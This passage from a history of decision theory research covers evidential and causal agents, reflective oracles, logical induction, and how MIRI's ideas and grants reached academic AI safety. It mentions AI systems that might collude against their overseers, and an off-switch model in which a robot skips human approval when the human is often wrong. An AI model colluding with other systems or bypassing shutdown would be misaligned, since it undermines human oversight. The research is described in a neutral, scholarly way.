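Policy-evidential: V(ha) = Σ μ(e | ha, π followed from the next step on) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

Here the sums run over the possible next observations, and V is zero once the agent's fixed lifetime is over. The first agent updates only on its next action, while the second also updates on all the actions it plans to take later. CDT has only one version, because interventions, whether immediate or planned, carry no evidence about the hidden state.

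Their example of a disagreement is a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying the parasite, which lowers its utility by 10 unless it first pays a doctor 4 for a cure. Without a visit to the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten and an infected one does 20% of the time. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1, but both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, because petting it is evidence of being infected.

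The action-evidential agent reasons that if it skips the doctor, there is a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance that it is infected and meets no kitten. Otherwise it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, and its probability of being infected is then 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Going is worth −4, so the agent sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence from the start. This lowers its probability of being infected from 50% to 11/31, or about 35%, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays home. A causal agent sees the doctor and would pet any kitten it met.

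The numbers depend on an odd detail of the model. Every agent makes a second yes-or-no choice, even if it meets no kitten and the choice has no effect. Under the policy, the agent chooses "no" in that case too. Infected agents do so only half the time, so in the formula this meaningless "no" counts as further evidence of good health. Without that choice, the same formula would give a 51% chance of infection and a value of −5.1 for skipping the doctor, and both evidential agents would go to the doctor. The two definitions still differ, but the kitten story alone does not explain the result.

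Two other examples extend Newcomb's problem. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made her prediction. It expects $501,000 without the contract, assuming an even chance that the million is there, and $700,000 with it. The example gives figures for a point that causal decision theorists concede, that it can be rational to bind oneself before the prediction. In the second example, the agent may look into the opaque box for free. Both evidential agents refuse, because they know they would take both boxes after looking.

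Everitt and his two co-authors judged decision theories by whether an agent that follows them wins, meaning that the agent gets the most utility. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails it in the parasite problem, so they accepted neither. LessWrong writers used the same standard, but the co-authors did not adopt the forum's timeless and updateless decision theories either. They wrote that no one had yet explicitly formalized these theories, and that their own causal graphs left out the logical link between an agent and its copy.

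### The grain of truth problem

Leike's paper with MIRI dealt with the other gap in AIXI. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game indefinitely and learn about each other by Bayesian updating. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy, if two conditions hold. Each player must respond optimally to its beliefs, and its initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategies the others are really using.

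The players need a set of strategies to have beliefs about, and it is hard to find one that includes the best responses of opponents who are reasoning about the same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the set consists of every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", plus the one that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these it faces, its best response is also in the set. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. A learner usually has to be more powerful than anything it can predict, so it is not in the set of strategies it has beliefs about, as is the case with AIXI.

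Hutter had included the problem in a list of open questions published in 2009, four years before Leike's first MIRI workshop. The tool for solving it came from the MIRI side, in *Reflective Oracles* by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), who wanted programs to be able to predict each other without simulating each other in an endless loop. They used an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult. The program gives the oracle a program T, an input x and a number p to find out whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle must return 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, and may choose at random.

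That last rule avoids a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, so the oracle's answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule then allows any answer. Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that there is an oracle that meets these conditions for every query at once.

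Leike and colleagues showed that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle. Their algorithm goes through a numbered list of all queries and assigns rough answers to the first few. It checks these answers by running each query's program for a limited number of steps, then adds another query and makes the answers more precise. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. It has only finitely many options at each stage, so every answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell from the output when it has.

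The solution uses the set of everything that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, α and β, whose values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. It can write a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2 and ask the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. The oracle returns 1 if α is better and 0 if β is better, and if they are equal, either answer will do. A program with the oracle can therefore find the best action, so the optimal learner belongs to the set it is learning about, and its environment can contain other learners as powerful as itself.

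This doesn't guarantee that the learners will play well if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues use matching pennies, where the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Each could do better by changing strategy. But two Bayesian players can both have a grain of truth and still begin nearly certain that any change would bring them zero reward forever. They will then never try one, so they will never discover the mistake.

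Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again, instead of averaging over all the environments it considers possible. The randomness makes it explore. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable environment with several such agents, and for any small number ε, the probability that an agent could gain at least ε by switching policy goes to zero over time. The result covers only the situations the agents reach, because they never learn about the others.

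Leike, who was at ANU, wrote the paper with Taylor and Fallenstein, who were at MIRI. It appeared at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established AI conference. The three thanked Hutter and Everitt for comments. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so an idea from MIRI became part of a computer science doctorate. This is better evidence of a transfer than the attendance lists. Ideas moved in both directions, since the problem came from Hutter and the oracle from MIRI.

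However, the paper brought mathematics into academic AI rather than a view about rational choice. Its agents end up in Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, which the logical decision theories were meant to avoid when an agent faces its own copy.

### Leike and Everitt in industry

Leike left this line of work soon after his doctorate. He spent some time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was at the AI company DeepMind by 2017. That year he and Paul Christiano, by then at OpenAI, helped write "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", in which people compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and the agent learned from their choices. In 2018 Leike, Everitt and four others proposed a research programme based on this approach, in which a system first learns from people's feedback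 what they want and then trains on what it has learned. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, began co-leading a team there on aligning very capable systems in 2023, and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Since 2017 he has mainly studied how to train AI systems to do what people intend, rather than which decision theory they should follow.

Everitt also went to DeepMind, and stayed closer to the subject. He worked on causal diagrams of incentives, which show an agent's decision, its reward and the variables that connect them. Researchers can use them to check, for example, whether a system that earns reward for clicks has an incentive to change its users' opinions. The diagrams resemble the causal graphs in his 2015 paper, though he could have taken them from Pearl or from decision analysis without MIRI's help. Ryan Carey and Eric Langlois, two of his co-authors on a 2021 paper about such incentives, had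 been at a MIRI workshop on machine learning and safety in April 2017, when Carey worked at MIRI.

The incentive diagrams assumed that agents follow CDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, extended the method to other theories. Matt MacDermott and Francesco Belardinelli were at Imperial College London, and UK Research and Innovation supported the work with public money. One reason the three researchers give for the work is that some AI safety proposals rely on several AI systems policing each other, on the assumption that each will do better by exposing the others. Systems that reason like one of the logical decision theories might instead cooperate with each other against their overseers.

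A mechanised causal graph has an extra node for each variable, which represents the rule that determines it. The rule behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule, D̃. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D̃ to the rule behind the prediction, because the predictor bases her prediction on how the agent decides. The three main theories then calculate the expected value of the utility U in different ways:

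CDT: E[U | do(D), observations]

EDT: E[U | D, observations]

Functional decision theory: E[U | do(D̃)]

Functional decision theory differs from CDT in two ways. It selects a rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed, which makes it updateless, like Dai's theory. It also uses a logical notion of causation, under which changing the output of one's own program changes the output of every copy. MacDermott and colleagues treat these differences separately, which gives six theories, and compare them on three problems. The second is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it.

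| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, but conditioning on observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |

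An agent that conditions on its observations always takes both transparent boxes, while an updateless agent always takes only one. The first agent will rarely see the million, so on average it wins as little as a two-boxer in the original problem. In the twin case, the agent's choice depends on whether it treats its twin's choice as linked to its own, either as evidence or through logic, and being updateless makes no difference.

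The analysis also makes a problem for functional decision theory easier to state. In principle, one could apply EDT by watching similar agents and recording what happens to them, and CDT by assigning actions to them at random. Functional decision theory requires knowing how the world would look if a program gave a different output everywhere, and nobody knows what experiment would show that. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which MIRI's workshops had struggled with. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute because it avoids this problem and seems to disagree with functional decision theory only in cases that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion.

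They describe their classification as essentially a simplified version of one that Scott Garrabrant of MIRI discussed informally online in 2021, and they thank him for feedback. By then, a researcher at one of the largest AI companies was writing about functional decision theory with academics at a British university, using ideas that first appeared on LessWrong.

### Reflective oracles in 2025

Hutter and Leike returned to the grain of truth problem with Taylor and Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They concede that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on agents that don't know the game. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. Leike is now listed at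 Anthropic, and Hutter at Google DeepMind and ANU. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker that made a grant to Wyeth in 2023, gave the work some support.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of the approach, which is that all the players have to use the same reflective oracle, and it is hard to see why independent agents would. The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent that predicts itself, so they apply the method to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions as it would predict anything else, and picks the best next action given that prediction, rather than searching through plans. The 2023 results assumed that the agent's real policy was among those it considered possible, and reflective oracles provide a set of policies for which this is true.

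In a footnote, Wyeth and colleagues point out that one of the 2023 formulas fails to update on the agent's latest action. As written, the formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist, while the rest of the 2023 paper treats it as an evidential one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) appeared three months later. It also uses reflective oracles, along with a new variant, to give learning agents accurate beliefs about each other. It treats Self-AIXI as only a partial answer to the problem Everitt, Leike and Hutter took up in 2015. Self-AIXI models itself but still does not regard itself as part of its environment.

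## The large grants of 2015 to 2017

In 2015, much more money became available than MIRI could offer for meetings like the one in Canberra. That January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the resulting grant competition was the first aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

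### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call on 22 January, and nearly 300 people and groups applied. According to its *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI would first screen short proposals and ask some applicants for full ones. Outside experts would review these in confidence, and a panel would then rank them. On 1 July FLI named 37 winning projects, which were to share about $7 million.

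Musk's gift covered $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding that there were more good proposals than FLI could afford to fund. It also hoped to have a say in the judging, and Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, of which ten advanced and four won awards. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy offered its money, though FLI might still have funded some of them by giving others less.

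Many of the people involved knew each other. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, helped FLI run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy. GiveWell disclosed that it employed Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, and that his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two of its analysts. GiveWell thought the panel had favoured neither academics nor established safety researchers. In 2017, Open Philanthropy counted eight awards to people or organisations within effective altruism, and thought the recipients were fairly likely to have pursued similar projects without the grants.

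Two awards went to work close to MIRI's, and two to professors who appear later in this history.

| Recipient | Institution in 2015 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI | $250,000 | Models and mathematical foundations for aligning very capable AI |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | $36,750 | Software for agents that reason about their own successors |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | $342,727 | AI that learns what people want by observing them |
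| Vincent Conitzer | Duke University | $200,000 | AI that makes moral judgements |

Fallenstein's award paid for research MIRI was already doing. The abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* lists three main aims. MIRI would improve its models of agents that do not resist correction, a problem that includes the shutdown button Yudkowsky had discussed with Steinhardt in 2013. It would study agents that are part of their environment, as Everitt and his co-authors were doing in Canberra. It would work on "obstacles to flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings", the subject of the FairBot paper.

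Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (2016) lists the project's outputs, including Critch's paper on cooperation between programs with limited time to search for proofs, Leike's paper on the grain of truth problem, and MIRI's August 2016 workshop on decision theory. It also reports that the logical framework behind FairBot lacked some features the researchers wanted in a theory of logical counterfactuals. The list connects FLI's money to a paper by a doctoral student in a university computer science department, but not as the paper's only cause. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so the award would have covered only about 15% of its costs even if MIRI had used it all in one year.

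Ramana Kumar was a doctoral student who worked on theorem provers, programs that construct and check formal proofs. His project concerned the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2013. Researchers had proposed partial solutions on paper. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), he planned to build simple agents that used them, and attended a MIRI workshop on the subject in April 2016. By January 2017 he was at Data61, an Australian government research body, and the University of New South Wales. That month he and Fallenstein presented the project at FLI's second conference. Their slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017), list a MIRI email address for him. Kumar and Fallenstein conceded that it was too early to prove AI systems safe, because nobody could yet specify what to prove, but thought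 AI systems might use proofs themselves.

Fallenstein and Kumar were collaborating before the grant. They published a paper together at a theorem-proving conference in August 2015, and FLI paid out its first money on 1 September. Kumar later told the Future of Life Institute (2019) that the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype agent would require.

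Some researchers who rejected MIRI's approach also took up its problem. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* includes an abstract from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, that cites Löb's theorem as a reason not to rely on proofs. IDSIA proposed instead to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that worked. Another project in the programme aimed to use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, to get good outcomes from large numbers of AI systems. Like MIRI's work, it dealt with how such systems interact, but it drew on established economics rather than a new account of rational choice.

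Russell's project had no evident connection with decision theory in the sense used here. The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* is to give AI systems something like people's ability to infer each other's preferences from their behavior.

Conitzer later came to direct a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon that studies cooperation among AI systems, but his 2015 award was for work on moral judgement. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016), his team asked people what they would do in moral dilemmas and used machine learning to find patterns in the answers. In a part of the project closer to his later work, the team wanted to add ethical considerations to game theory and planned experiments with the trust game. In this game, one player can hand over money, which then grows, and the other decides how much to return. A selfish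 second player returns nothing, so standard theory predicts that the first player will hand over nothing, but real players often behave differently. Conitzer thought that pure altruism was easy to model, but that the sense of owing someone for what they did earlier was not. This question about obligation does not require anyone to predict another player or treat their own choice as evidence about that player's, so it gives no sign that Conitzer was working on Newcomb-like problems at the time.

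The awards to Fallenstein and Kumar came to $286,750, about 4% of the announced total. Open Philanthropy later worried that some applicants to programmes like this would relabel work they meant to do anyway. MIRI didn't need to relabel its research, which was already about AI safety, but the effect was similar because the programme mostly helped it continue that research.

### Two grants in August 2016

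Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016. That August it gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Russell, and it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year.

Open Philanthropy explained the first grant by saying that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to take up AI safety and establish the subject as part of computer science. It knew of no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he would not have announced a centre without substantially more money.

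Decision theory was not the stated purpose of the grant, and it is not on the list of topics CHAI might study. The list begins with value alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want, for example by inferring their goals from text and video). It also includes goals that nobody can define completely (such as health), the structure of human values, and conceptual questions about ideal value systems and conflicts between people. Three of the professors named as collaborators (Joseph Halpern, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman) had spoken at events that MIRI helped organise in 2015 and 2016. So some of CHAI's founders had met MIRI researchers, but they could have joined for any of the listed topics.

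Open Philanthropy described several conversations with Russell before the grant but did not mention a technical review of his work. It forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It scrutinized MIRI's application much more closely. MIRI had no university behind it and few publications that an outsider could use to judge it.

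### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess, because few outsiders knew enough about it. It began by asking MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, so that it could judge what additional employees might contribute. This also excluded older work with Paul Christiano, who was by then an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

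| Result | Subject | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Systems that reason about their own proofs | 1 | Technically impressive |
| Vadim Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and others, "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | Competent but unimpressive |
| Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | Competent but unimpressive |
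| Logical induction (unpublished) | Logical uncertainty | None | Reviewed only by Dewey and Christiano |

Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result confidential, so MIRI's researchers presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano.

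Dewey, now a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research agenda could make advanced AI safer, and talked to its staff many times. Finally, Dewey met for a day with Holden Karnofsky, the four advisers and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, to discuss what they had found.

They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agent foundations research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work they could fund. The advisers mostly did not think solving the problems on MIRI's agenda was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. By one summary of their discussion, the output they had reviewed was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce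 in one to three years, and considerably less than a supervised student would have produced.

That comparison covers only the five results. None of them was a paper on decision theory, although MIRI published Critch's and Leike's papers in the same period. The advisers considered the agenda as a whole, so their doubts about its relevance extend to decision theory, but their judgement of technical quality does not, because they reviewed no examples of decision theory work.

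The advisers were not new to the argument either. Steinhardt and Amodei had questioned MIRI's approach in the 2013 conversation. Christiano had written papers with MIRI's staff and was the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy noted that he had thought about these questions the longest, and took his view as a reason to doubt its own negative assessment. People who have spent years on a problem may understand it better, but they are also more likely to think it matters.

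Open Philanthropy decided against funding maximal growth at MIRI, which would have taken $1.5 million a year for two years and let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and settled on $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget and similar to what it expected to give some of the stronger academic applicants.

It had several reasons for giving anything. Its assessment might be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to support such unusual work. MIRI increased the number of people thinking about AI risk and the variety of their approaches, and some of its staff had begun machine learning research that might go better. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI also deserved some support for having written about value alignment in detail as far back as 2001. Part of the money compensated MIRI for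 the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that MIRI's way of talking about value alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It was also concerned that MIRI had little contact with academics and almost no practical experience with machine learning. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2013, and MIRI had since held more than a dozen workshops.

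### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews came in, MIRI wrote down its prediction that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made real progress. When it announced the grant on 6 September, MIRI (2016) reported that the reviews mostly matched its predictions, though it had not been very confident in them.

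If MIRI was right that even good work would get bad reviews, a bad review was weak evidence against its work. But anyone could use the same argument to dismiss criticism of bad work, and a funder still needs some way to decide what to fund. Open Philanthropy acknowledged MIRI's prediction but saw no compelling alternative to reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

MIRI accepted many of the individual criticisms. Its main objection concerned "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", which the reviewers had thought unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere. According to MIRI, the two papers had led directly to logical induction, the confidential result. If the reviewers could not foresee this, either MIRI had explained the papers badly or nobody could have judged their importance from the papers alone. Other people could check MIRI's claim about the papers once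 it published the result.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a method for reasoning under logical uncertainty by giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so every provable statement has a probability of 1. Real reasoners don't have time to work out all those consequences. No computer could calculate the 10^100th digit of π in a reasonable time, for example, so it would be odd to be certain that it is a 7, or that it isn't.

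Scott Garrabrant led the work. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market:

1. For each mathematical statement there is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the probability that the reasoner gives the statement.
2. Every day, a slow but reliable theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.
3. The traders are all the programs that can work out reasonably quickly, from past prices, what to buy or sell.
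4. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it can lose but none to what it can gain.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices.

Suppose one digit of π in ten is a 7, with no pattern that a quick program could find, and the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share for each new digit. It receives 30 cents every time and pays out $1 one time in ten, so it makes an average of 20 cents per share. If it waits for earlier bets to be settled before making new ones, it can limit its risk and still make money forever. No trader can do this against a logical inductor, so the inductor's price must approach 10 cents.

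By the same reasoning, if a quick program lists provable statements whose proofs get longer and longer, a trader that buys a share in each for less than $1 will profit every time. The price of each statement when it is listed must therefore approach $1 as the list goes on, possibly long before the theorem prover reaches the proofs.

The algorithm goes through the possible traders, adding one each day with a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the traders together could gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. A fixed-point argument, like the one game theorists use to show that a game has a Nash equilibrium, proves that such prices always exist.

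A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about itself. One such statement is "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. The method requires each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. The price ends up close to 50 cents, where none of them can profit. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by sometimes giving random answers.

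The two papers the reviewers disliked each solved part of this problem. One was about respecting logical relationships between statements, and the other about learning from how often similar statements had turned out true. Logical induction does both, which supports MIRI's claim that the papers were steps towards it.

This is attractive for decision theory because a statement can be about a program. An agent can assign a probability to "the predictor's program outputs 'one box'" without running the program, and can hold beliefs about its own future output in the same way. Revathi Kumar reports that the researchers saw this as an early model of limited reasoners thinking about each other and were "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with decision theory and counterfactuals.

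It did not solve the problem of logical counterfactuals. An agent that is nearly certain it will take one box has hardly any basis for estimating what would happen if it took both. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use, and its main guarantees apply only in the long run.

### The 2017 grant and later funding

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy had planned a fuller reassessment two years after the first grant but acted sooner, largely because of one person's very positive review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer but described them as a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, with an outstanding reputation in the field. Until then it had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

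None of the eight outside reviewers in 2016 had seen logical induction, so the new review was the first independent opinion of the result MIRI thought was its best. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a better case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the work was so different from other AI safety research. It had also made more grants in the area by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

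In 2016, CHAI, a university centre, received a grant worth $1.11 million a year, more than twice MIRI's $500,000. MIRI's new grant was worth $1.25 million a year, slightly more than CHAI's. Both organisations later received further support.

| Recipient | Grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016, one year | $500,000 |
| MIRI | 2017, three years | $3,750,000 |
| MIRI | 2019, two years | $2,652,500 |
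| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 |
| CHAI | 2016, five years | $5,555,550 |
| CHAI | Renewal, five years | $11,955,246 |

These grants total about $14.6 million for MIRI and $17.5 million for CHAI, excluding a separate $150,000 for MIRI to help people retrain in AI safety. MIRI's 2019 grant supplemented its 2017 grant, and while the two overlapped, MIRI received an average of nearly $2.6 million a year. The renewal brought CHAI's funding to about $2.4 million a year. Open Philanthropy described the renewal as money to expand research and student training on the risks of advanced AI, and updated the amount in April 2024.

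The increase for MIRI does not show a growing interest in decision theory. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that its view of the arguments for and against MIRI had not changed much. A committee that advised on grants to EA organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements. All four of MIRI's grants in the table were for general support, so MIRI could spend the money on workshops, engineers and machine learning as well as decision theory.

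### MIRI and its funder since 2021

In 2021, Beckstead and his colleague Joe Carlsmith discussed decision theory online with Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, published the conversation, and a reader wondered why Open Philanthropy staff were suddenly interested. Carlsmith replied that his interest was mostly personal, though he thought the subject had broader relevance. He and Beckstead had both trained as philosophers, and nothing in the exchange indicates that it influenced a grant.

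Bensinger (2021), *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, is more useful as a summary of what MIRI's researchers still disagreed about. In it, Garrabrant sorts decision theories by whether the agent identifies with its algorithm or with one physical copy of it, whether it reasons evidentially or causally, and whether it is updateless. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli sorted them in much the same way two years later, and this is probably the discussion they credited. Demski thought nearly everyone who had studied the subject agreed that an agent should choose as if it controlled every sufficiently similar copy of itself. He regarded the other two questions as open.

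Beckstead asked what "sufficiently resembled" meant in practice. He wanted to know how many extra votes a candidate gets if one supporter's decision to vote is linked to the decisions of similar people. Demski suggested asking how strongly the decisions are correlated, perhaps after setting aside some of what the voter knows. But he thought a voter who would change her mind because of such an argument belonged to a very small group, and should mostly act as if she were casting a single vote.

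In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations researchers left during that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's remaining researchers mainly study how governments could agree on such a halt and check that others comply.

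Open Philanthropy has also moved towards experiments on existing AI systems. Its 2025 call for technical safety research offered $40 million across 21 areas, most of them about language models and none of them about decision theory. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. The decision theory discussion has continued without either organisation leading it. In July 2026, LessWrong contributors posted "Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as 'commitment theory'" and "Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics". Both posts link to the 2021 exchange.

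## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

Stuart Russell launched CHAI, a research group at UC Berkeley, in August 2016 with a grant from Open Philanthropy. According to CHAI's *About*, its goal is to redirect AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". The faculty listed in CHAI's *Our People* include Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who work on robotics and machine learning at Berkeley; Bart Selman at Cornell; Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh at Michigan; and two psychologists, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, who moved from Berkeley to Princeton. Wellman and Singh have worked on game theory, but none of the biographies mentions Newcomb's problem or anything like it.

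### Machines that don't know what people want

CHAI's main idea is that a machine should be uncertain about its own objective. Researchers usually give an AI system a fixed goal to pursue as well as it can, which works badly if they specify the wrong one. In an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with probabilities for what she might want and revises them as it watches what she does. Because she knows it is watching, she may act in ways that teach it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, set out this model with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan in 2016.

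The same four researchers applied the idea to off switches in 2017. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth 10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and leaves the switch alone, the person will let it continue only in the good case, so waiting is worth 6 and the robot has a reason to let her decide. That reason disappears if the robot is certain what she wants, and it weakens if she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so with these numbers the robot should act without waiting if she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

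This is one answer to the shutdown-button problem that Yudkowsky put to Steinhardt in 2013, but it uses only ordinary expected utility. Nobody has predicted what the robot will do, so CDT and EDT lead to the same choice. Hadfield-Menell attended a MIRI workshop in August 2016, though its subject was machine learning and safety.

Questions closer to decision theory arise when there are several machines. The simplest assistance game has one person and one robot, but CHAI (2022) describes it as also modelling all humanity and all its machines, with each group treated as a single player. *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) listed "Theory of embedded agency" and "Cooperation with multiple AI systems" among the centre's future plans. "Embedded agency" was MIRI's name for the study of agents that are part of their environment, so CHAI was using at least some of MIRI's vocabulary by then.

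### Andrew Critch and bounded proofs

Andrew Critch had the clearest connection to MIRI. He did his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, applying algebraic geometry to machine learning models. He attended MIRI workshops in April and July 2013. The April workshop led to the FairBot paper, though he did not co-write it. He worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital in New York before becoming a research fellow at MIRI. He moved to UC Berkeley between November 2016, when MIRI still listed him as its own researcher, and November 2017, when it gave Berkeley as his affiliation.

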